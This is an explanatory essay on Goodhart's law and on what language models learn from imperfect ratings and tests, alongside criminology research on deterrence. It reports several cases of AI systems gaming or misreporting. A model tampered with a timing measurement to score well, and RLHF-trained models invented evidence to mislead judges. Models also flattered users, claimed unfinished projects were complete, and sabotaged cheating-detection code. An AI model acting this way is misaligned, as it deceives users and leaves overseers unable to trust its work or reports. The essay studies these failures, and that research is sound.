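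Sanctions therefore follow harm closely when the victims or an independent observer can detect the harm itself soon after it happens and trace it to whoever caused it. Those who detect it must benefit from reporting it, or at least not suffer for reporting it. The offender must be unable to predict when anyone will look, and hiding the harm must leave him worse off than avoiding it. The penalty must outweigh his gain, and somebody must be able to impose it. A later section considers whether courts can make up for a low chance of detection by awarding larger damages.

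The last condition matters especially for Hanson's example of retiring abroad. A pensioner can live safely among people who don't share her values because the police are stronger than any one of her neighbours. If an AI system, or several acting together, could defeat the police or control the courts, people with perfect monitoring would know what it had done but have no way to penalise it.

Well before that point, AI could change how much it costs to hide violations and to detect them. If a capable system could forge disposal records for almost nothing, the factory owner's chance of conviction would fall to 1%, and only a fine of more than $10 million would deter him. But a regulator could use another system to compare every disposal record with the factory's solvent purchases. If that brought the chance of conviction back to 20%, the original fine of $1 million would be enough. That would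 depend partly on the regulator's system reporting everything it found.

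## When does optimising a measure defeat its purpose?

A regulator who wants a clean river might check a factory's disposal records. The records are a measure, something she can observe in place of what she cares about. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law: the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises it, meaning they search for whatever scores highest.

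The argument about AI depends on this law, because ratings and tests are measures of what developers want. But optimising a measure often achieves its purpose. For example, a chess player who tries to raise her rating will mostly get better at chess.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can defeat its purpose. In regressional Goodhart, a high score partly reflects luck or something irrelevant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores come from unusual conditions where the measure no longer works, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a hurricane. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score without changing what it measures, like a teacher who alters pupils' marks. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits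 the measure. According to a popular story, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

### When harder selection still helps

Suppose a foundation awards scholarships by test marks, and each mark is the applicant's true ability plus an error. Ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The error is also normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of s², and has nothing to do with ability. The best estimate of ability from a mark is then the mark times the covariance of ability and mark, divided by the variance of the mark. The covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + s², so:

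expected ability at mark u = u ÷ (1 + s²)

If s is 1, an applicant with a mark of 4 has an expected ability of only 2, but a higher mark still means a higher expected ability. The top scorer has an expected ability of about 1.8 among 100 applicants and about 2.7 among 10,000. With perfect marking, these figures would be 2.5 and 3.9. Marking errors therefore reduce what the foundation gains from harder selection, but never make harder selection harmful.

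Now suppose the markers get 999 applicants in 1,000 exactly right and make a mistake about the other one. The mistake always adds at least one point, and the chance that it adds more than x points is 1/x². A quarter of mistakes therefore add more than two points, and one in a hundred adds more than ten. This marking looks far better than the noisy kind, but the results get worse once the foundation sets a high enough pass mark:

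| Pass mark | Average ability of those who pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Only one applicant in 3.5 million has a true ability of 5 or more, but about one in 22,000 reaches that mark through a mistake. Nearly everyone who passes is therefore an ordinary applicant with a badly wrong mark. Statisticians call errors like these heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

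*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of everything that passes falls back to the overall average as the pass mark rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, this average instead rises without limit.

If the result falls back to the average, the foundation has done no better than it would have with a lottery. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further optimisation does harm. They prove that the form also depends on the tail distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

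In RLHF, developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to limit the damage from faulty ratings. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work if the rating errors have heavy tails. For example, a model could answer as before except for one unusual answer in a million, which mistakenly received a score of ten million. Its average score would rise by ten points, but its behaviour would hardly change and its answers would be no more useful.

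They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which predict human ratings in RLHF. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 texts written by another model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. But they couldn't search every possible text, and the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is untrue in practice. For example, a measure could be exactly right about excellent and terrible work but very noisy about middling work. Its errors would be light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores would go to middling work.

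### Measures that leave something out

A measure can also fail because it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100.

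Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 18, and no amount can fall below zero. Its software optimises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The total may rise at first, perhaps to the maximum of 20, with 5 units of each. But the software continues until it reaches about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. It can't stop earlier, because cutting any remaining variety would free attention for a little more revenue.

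Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any measure that omits something valued will eventually push total value below any given level. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Another is that the omitted things can fall low enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this second condition may not hold. Variety and well-being couldn't fall below zero in the website example, so if the total had started at 12, ending at 14.1 would have been a gain. Neth adds that the theorem excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although measures can clearly fail in such cases too. His simpler condition is that people currently have some of something the measure omits, and that losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. Optimisation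 will then eventually leave them worse off than they are now. A university department that counts publications may satisfy this condition, since no number of papers would make up for having nothing significant to say. Both results describe where optimisation ends up but not how soon it gets there.

A measure can sometimes leave out part of what matters without doing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a measure unhackable if raising the score can never lower true value. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the robot scores one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. If it scores only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even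 though the owner would be better off with those two clean.

Even the measure with two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can make some choices at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can randomise freely, a measure is hackable unless its ranking of all behaviours matches the owner's exactly or one of the two rankings treats all behaviours as equal.

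This means only that some way of raising the score would make things worse, and a system may never take it. The robot that gets the highest score for two rooms will clean both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a measure that initially correlates with true value is hackable only if the highest-scoring behaviour is worse than the system's starting behaviour. If the robot had started by tossing a coin for each room, it would have cleaned 1.5 rooms on average, so cleaning two is an improvement.

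A measure can also be right about almost every outcome and still lead to disaster when optimised. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. A system that shares their first three ratings but gives the crash a 1 will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, one wrong rating can produce the worst outcome, however many outcomes there are. With 20 switches, a system could agree with people about more than a million settings and still choose a crash. The proof shows that such ratings are possible, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

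*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an error that developers could easily make, which is to give a system a little credit for a step towards its goal. Suppose a system scores 100 points for reaching its goal but then needs about 1,000 steps to reach it again, an average of 0.1 points a step. If it also scores 5 points for every step it spends halfway there, it will score most by staying halfway and never reaching the goal. A charity that judged its staff partly by money raised might likewise keep raising money and never spend it.

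### How far can developers push a reward model?

A well-known experiment on this question is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores given by the smaller models kept rising, but those given by the large model rose and then fell.

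In one version, the language model wrote n answers to each question and the small reward model picked the best. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gain by the large model's ratings roughly followed this formula, where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

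The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the problem. The curves may differ for real people, since the large reward model only imitated human judgement.

These curves are hard to explain if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, because further optimisation should then keep helping. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, optimising its scores makes answers worse by padding them. They also think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

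Overoptimisation isn't inevitable, at least with the amounts of optimisation researchers have tried. Pan and colleagues built imperfect measures for nine tasks, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five, according to Skalse and colleagues. In some experiments the true score collapsed suddenly after a long rise, so a developer who saw steady progress would have had little warning.

One remedy is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. If the scholarship foundation had a million applicants, the top mark would probably come from a mistake of 30 points or more. The foundation would get an average ability of 3.0 by choosing at random from everyone with a mark above 3. But it would need to know something about its markers' mistakes to pick a good cut-off.

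### Choosing an answer and influencing the judge

The foundation chooses among applicants whose abilities and marks it can't change. Similarly, a language model that writes 100 answers and submits the best is choosing among answers whose quality and scores are already fixed. An applicant who bribes a marker, by contrast, raises her mark without becoming more able. An AI system could do the same by persuading a rater that poor work is good, or by altering the file that stores its score. Volkswagen did it by programming cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it.

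Selection can only choose among the answers a model produces. If one answer in a billion would completely deceive a rater, a model that writes 100 answers at random has about a one-in-ten-million chance of producing one, but a model that can predict the rater's judgements well may be able to write one on its first attempt.

This danger grows with capability because the skills that make a system useful for honest work, such as understanding people, planning and programming, are also the skills it would need to influence its judge. Developers can't easily remove them without making the system less useful. The penalty for moving away from a model's original behaviour discourages brilliant honest answers as well as brilliant deceptions.

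Capability also reduces one reason to cheat, since a student who can solve every exam problem gains nothing by stealing the answers. Cheating is still tempting when the work is too hard, or when the judge prefers something other than good work. If an examiner marks correct answers wrong, even a capable student may score higher by learning what the examiner expects.

### Can developers keep repairing the measure?

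If a measure fails only after long optimisation, developers could replace it before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model. At regular intervals, a person chooses a new measure based on the things that currently matter most and least, and the system leaves everything else unchanged. The process eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure everything they value and how much each thing matters, in which case they would hardly need an imperfect measure. He thinks a more modest version is plausible, in which people stop optimising when they sense things getting worse and try to design a better measure.

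In the discussion of Kumar's list, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this only moves the problem. Developers have to notice that a measure has failed, and whatever they use to notice is the measure they are really optimising. That measure is also imperfect, because people often can't tell that something has gone wrong, even afterwards. For example, a developer might replace ratings with user surveys, then replace the surveys when users complain, but she would still miss harms that nobody complained about.

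Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a reward causes updates that change how a model thinks, and isn't necessarily something the model tries to obtain. If a developer penalises a model whenever she catches it lying, it might learn to be honest or learn some rule that nobody expected, but it wouldn't necessarily start caring about penalties. Kumar suggested that if training found whatever scores highest, it would produce a system that pursues high scores. Turner disagreed, pointing out that people learn from rewards in their brains throughout their lives, yet most of what they want isn't reward.

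Turner is right that a developer can't infer a model's goals from the measure used to train it. The theorems about overoptimisation describe systems that search for the highest score, and a trained model may not do that. Training updates also reinforce only what a model has done, so a model that has never tampered with its score has never been rewarded for tampering.

But a model that doesn't want high ratings can still pick up its raters' errors, such as a preference for reassuring reports. Wentworth's argument also applies to the developers themselves. If they try many training methods and keep the one whose models seem best behaved, they are selecting for models that seem well behaved, whatever those models want. After discussing this with Wentworth, Turner agreed that developers can't solve alignment by watching what models do and adjusting their training unless they have some theory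 to help them interpret what they see.

A more hopeful reply is that judging work is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is right. One participant in the discussion hoped AI systems could extend this advantage by helping people judge. In a method called debate, for example, two systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

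This works best when a fault is easy to see once someone points it out, as with a wrong line in a proof. But a drug's side effects may not appear for decades, and advice on whether to marry may be impossible to check. Wentworth also replied that a judge has to be hard to fool in nearly every case, because a system that optimises for approval will look for the exceptions. Suppose a judge catches 99% of bad answers. If one answer in ten is bad and the system doesn't take the judge into account when submitting them, only about one approved answer in 900 will be bad. But a system that keeps submitting different bad answers will get one approved after about 100 attempts, and a system that can predict the judge's mistakes may need only one attempt.

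Because judging work is easier than producing it, we have good reason to expect careful training to succeed on tasks where people can check the result, especially if developers limit how hard a system searches for approval. We have much less reason to trust a system that can predict what its judges will approve better than they can find its faults.

### Measures of knowledge fail too

Goodhart's law applies to measures of knowledge as well as to measures of good conduct. Neth cites test scores as a measure of education and citations as a measure of good research. Pupils who practise exam technique may get higher marks without learning more. Physical tests can fail in the same way. Skalse and colleagues mention a computer-designed circuit that was meant to generate its own radio signals but instead picked them up from nearby computers.

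An agent can also mislead itself by optimising its own estimates. Suppose a mining company surveys 100 sites and buys the one with the highest forecast profit. If the forecast errors vary as much as the true profits, and both are normally distributed, the site's profit will on average exceed the mean by only half as much as forecast. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, because the company can work out how much to discount its forecasts. Since overpaying loses it money, the company has good reason to apply that discount and to look for mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point in a geologist's report. It could also drill a test hole before buying.

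Now suppose a manager at the company gets a bonus for each site he recommends, based on its forecast profit. He gains from the misplaced decimal point, so he has a reason to leave it there or make another error like it. The manager and the company may understand the report equally well, but only the company loses from the mistake.

Like the manager, a model that gains points from a faulty answer key or a biased rater has little reason to repair the measure, whereas a model whose own plans depend on the facts has good reason to, as the company does. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't favour beliefs over values by itself, because the difference comes from who has a reason to repair the measure.

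Beliefs lose some of this advantage when other people control the evidence. In the 1990s, investors valued the Canadian company Bre-X at billions of dollars because its rock samples from a site in Indonesia contained a lot of gold, which someone had added. The investors had every reason to want the truth, but they learned it only in 1997, after another mining company, Freeport-McMoRan, drilled its own holes there and found almost no gold.

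## What do AI systems learn from human approval and from automatic tests?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human ratings and on automatic checks, such as unit tests. Models have learned to exploit ratings, for example through flattery, and they have also learned to exploit tests, so human judgement is not the only thing that leads training astray. Some ratings and tests are much harder to exploit than others.

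Ratings also lose accuracy before they reach the model being trained, because reward models predict them imperfectly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's collection of 160,800 human choices between two texts. The reward model still gave the rejected text the higher score in 26% of pairs. Some of these mismatches may be due to the raters, since a separate language model also disagreed with many of the same choices.

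### Judges with three minutes to decide

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what small models learn from judges who are easy to fool. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the puzzle's unit tests, 34 on average.

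For the questions, the researchers trained the model on scores from a reward model. One version of the reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, and another from human judgements of this task. The researchers had too few human ratings of the programs, so they imitated a hurried judge. Because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, they gave the model full marks for any program that passed the two easiest tests.

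Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged work from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
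| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. The judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazy.

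After RLHF, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs became harder to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those. One such program passed only 27% of the full test set. The model's program for the same puzzle before RLHF had passed 58%, but often failed the first test a judge tried.

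Wen and colleagues also trained models on the right answers, and on all the unit tests instead of two. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges much less. In the programming task, both training signals came from automatic tests, with no human grading. Training on two easy tests produced code that looked right, while training on all the tests produced more code that worked.

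Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, blame much of this well-known result on serious bugs. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training code cut every story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. In their rerun, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

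The critics gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose along with its reward. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Cutting the stories again lowered accuracy sharply but did not bring back the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made some difference. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the puzzle descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

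Wen and colleagues replied that developers often shorten texts in training, and that real judges can't check long documents either. The critics are right that the study doesn't show ordinary RLHF making models misleading by default, but it shows what a model can learn when neither it nor its judge can see the evidence. The corrected version suggests that honest answers score better when both can see it.

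### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it too readily agreed with users and flattered them. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

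OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

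OpenAI's usual evaluations of the model looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. OpenAI later called this decision wrong.

Human judgement both helped cause the model's flattery and exposed it. Testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the approval figures, and within two days of the full release the company could see the problem from early use and feedback. But this flattery was crude, and many people saw it. A model that flattered people only when they were unlikely to notice could have kept its good ratings for much longer. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model if testers have serious doubts, even when users like it.

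### How strongly do people reward agreement?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly troubling plans, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Developers have since replaced many of these models, including GPT-4o, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

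In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who asked for ratings at the end of the conversation would have concluded that the flattering model was an improvement.

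The experiment had no neutral model for comparison, so the critical model may have produced part of the difference by making people more apologetic. It also measured what people intended to do about the quarrel, which may differ from what they did. But the ratings are themselves the kind of signal developers use, and Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in all three of their experiments, with 2,405 participants in total.

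People don't always reward flattery, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three large collections of human choices between answers. In the Chatbot Arena data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. In Community Alignment, a five-country collection designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 16% and 14%.

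The collections differed more when agreement would have been a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may choose the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment participants may think more about values. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which sells AI products. They used a language model for scoring, though it matched human verdicts about 92% of the time in tests. If their explanation is right, developers can reduce the bias toward agreement by changing whom they ask and what they ask those people to judge.

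Some sycophancy may have little to do with a wish for approval. The same study found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a matching profile of the user appeared just before the question. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models are supposed to learn from what they read in a conversation, and may give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models switched from a correct medical or mathematical answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. If a model does this because it overestimates the user's knowledge, its mistake is a false belief. Developers would then need to take care that training the model to resist bad claims doesn't also make it ignore good ones.

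### Models that cheat on automatic tests

Flattery doesn't affect a unit test, but the test checks only what its author thought to include. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that leading models were cheating on tasks scored by programs. On one set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts. In one case, o3 had to make a program run faster but interfered with the timing instead. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. The research tasks let o3 see more of how the scoring worked, which may explain the difference.

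METR also asked o3 ten times whether cheating like this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. This fits the argument from section one better than any result about flattery does, because the model could accurately describe what people wanted and still did something else that scored well. METR asked only afterwards, though, so the model may not have considered the user's wishes while it was cheating.

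Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust. In August 2026, METR reported that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

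One advantage of automatic tests over human judges is that they usually give the same result each time. An engineer who closes a loophole can rerun the test on the same work and see whether it still passes. But she has to suspect a loophole first, and she is less likely to do so when a score is slightly inflated than when it is implausibly good.

### Does cheating at coding spread?

Bushnaq pointed out that cheating on a well-made test can teach a model persistence and skill. An experiment at Anthropic found that it can also teach much worse things. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first had a model read documents about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding exercises with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's real training programme.

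The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour got worse in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises, although nobody had rewarded the worse behaviour. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans and reasoned privately about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

The experiment shows that a faulty test of code can affect how a model treats people, even though answers in coding are unusually clear. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats and chosen exercises where cheating worked. A later section covers other cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's conduct more broadly.

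Several measures reduced the spread. The most obvious was to prevent the cheating by closing loopholes or penalising it. Ordinary RLHF on conversations helped only partly, and more varied RLHF helped more. After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated almost every time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers think a model normally associates cheating with other bad behaviour because the two go together in the text it was trained on. Cheating with permission is more like bluffing at poker, which people don't take as a sign of general dishonesty.

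The tests rewarded the same kind of cheating in both versions of the experiment, but the model's behavior in other situations differed greatly between the two. What a model learns from a signal therefore depends on more than which behavior is rewarded. Developers can sometimes limit the harm from a bad signal without fixing it, at least if they know about the fault.

### Work that looks finished

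Redwood Research's 2026 essay on models that aim at apparent success includes examples from its author's own work. When he gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5 large projects with vague instructions, it often skipped the harder parts and then reported that it had finished. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. He also had other copies of the model review the work, but they sometimes judged a failed project successful because the write-up was confident. In some attempts, the model cheated and got less done than in honest ones, but the work looked better to the reviewers.

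He suspects that poor grading in training, especially of work that is hard to check, has rewarded bad habits in the models. He doesn't think they are planning to deceive anyone. He says he uses models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone on very difficult projects, and expects people who closely supervise models on ordinary programming to see fewer problems.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". The researcher thinks this is partly because people can still read what a model has done and find the faults. He considers the misconduct seen so far, including misconduct that spread from cheating, the easy version of the problem, and expects much more trouble when models do work that nobody can follow.

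The two writers disagree about how well current models behave, but both think the danger grows as work becomes harder to check. A developer's tests can provide rates and comparisons, but only for faults that someone thought to measure. The Redwood essay gives no such rates, and Anthropic has released newer models since it was published. Even so, the GPT-4o episode is a good reason to take experienced users' impressions seriously, because OpenAI's measurements looked fine while its testers felt something was wrong. The developers' reports are probably a fair guide to how models behave on short, closely supervised tasks, but a poor guide to the long projects the Redwood author describes.

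He also gave a 70% chance that the bad behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. If models become as reliable on those tasks as on tasks like his, checking matters less than he and the Anthropic researcher believe.

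### People, programs and good checks

During training, how well work is checked matters more than whether a person or a program checks it. A person who has read the whole story can give a better signal than two easy unit tests, but 34 tests can give a better signal than a student with only ten minutes. A good check has to cover what the developers want, have access to the evidence and be hard for the model to influence. Neither people nor programs meet all these conditions by default.

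Even so, developers will find values harder to check than most facts. They can run a program to see whether it works, but they can't easily find out whether a model's advice left someone better off five years later. It is even harder to check how a model would behave if it were sure nobody was looking. So the argument about AI can still hold even though models cheat on automatic tests, because more of good conduct is hard to check.

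But some knowledge is hard to check too, such as the results of conceptual work, where the Redwood author found that models barely tried. A model could learn in training to write reliable code and still reason carelessly about the causes of a war. If it later needed to know those causes for a plan of its own, it would have a reason to take more care, but that reason would not come from its training.

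## Does punishment change motives or teach concealment?

Becker's model treats an offender's wants as fixed, so a fine can change what he does but not what he cares about. The factory owner who laid a hidden pipe never came to care about the river. Parents and judges have usually hoped that punishment would also change what people care about, and sometimes it does.

Suppose a manager catches a shop assistant stealing from the till and docks his pay. The assistant may stop because he expects her to catch him if he does it again, which is deterrence. She may move him to the stockroom, where he can't reach the till. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and prison is the usual example. He may come to feel that stealing from her is wrong. Or he may keep stealing and hide the thefts by recording fake refunds.

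In all four cases the manager sees a till that balances. To find out what her punishment did, she would have to look where he doesn't expect her to, or stop checking and see what happens:

| Effect of the punishment | Thefts he expects her to notice | Thefts he expects her to miss | After the punishment and checks end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer | No change | Thefts return |
| Incapacitation | Fewer | Fewer | Thefts return once he is back at the till |
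| Change in what he wants | Fewer | Fewer | Thefts stay rare |
| Better hiding | Fewer | More | He no longer bothers to hide them |

Real punishments often have several of these effects at once. Most research on crime also relies on police and court records, so researchers face the same problem as the manager.

### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the punishment does. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin specifies that it is the arrest that has to be certain, whatever the courts do afterwards.

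In Florida, a person arrested the day after his eighteenth birthday normally faces the adult courts, which makes that birthday a good test of whether harsher sentences deter crime. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the expected time in custody more than tripled at eighteen, but offending fell by only about 2%, too little to distinguish from no change. It should have dropped at once if long sentences deterred young people. Incapacitation could not have caused an immediate drop, because the longer sentences had not yet kept anyone in custody for longer.

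In September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, which made punishment less certain. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenæs, robbery and theft then rose steeply, while fraud and embezzlement, where the victim can usually name the culprit, rose much less. The war may have made people more desperate, but that doesn't easily explain the difference. The police had evidently kept some Danes from stealing without changing their desire to steal.

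The speed of punishment may matter too. In a 2024 paper for the research company NSI, the psychologist Tom Tyler ranks it behind certainty but ahead of severity. Trials have had mixed results. In Hawaii, some offenders on probation went to jail for a few days immediately after each failed drug test. Over the next year the police arrested 21% of them, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. But when four other states tried the same approach with more than 1,500 people, it didn't reduce arrests overall.

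### Does prison reform people?

If prison improved people's motives, or just frightened them, former prisoners should reoffend less than similar offenders who got probation. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 981 estimates from 116 studies that compared custody with milder sentences. On average, people sentenced to custody reoffended slightly more, with a correlation of 0.079. If 46% of the people given milder sentences reoffended, about 54% of those sentenced to custody would.

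That average probably makes prison look worse than it is, because judges tend to imprison the offenders most likely to offend again, and about half the estimates did not adjust for this. The most convincing studies used natural experiments, such as the random assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges, and found practically no correlation between custody and reoffending (−0.005). Petrich and colleagues found no type of study, sentence or offender for which custody tended to reduce reoffending.

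An average near zero could conceal large effects in opposite directions. Prison may frighten some inmates away from crime, while others learn more about it from their cellmates or lose the job and marriage that had kept them out of trouble. The College of Policing's *Imprisonment and other custodial sanctions* suggests that custody exposes people to more influences towards crime and fewer away from it. Over 95% of the estimates were based on arrests, convictions or returns to prison, so inmates who had only learned to avoid the police would have appeared reformed.

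The studies compare prison with probation and similar sentences, which are also punishments, and they leave out the crimes that inmates couldn't commit while imprisoned. They therefore don't show that prison is useless. The National Institute of Justice accepts that prison keeps offenders off the street but considers it unlikely to deter them from later crimes.

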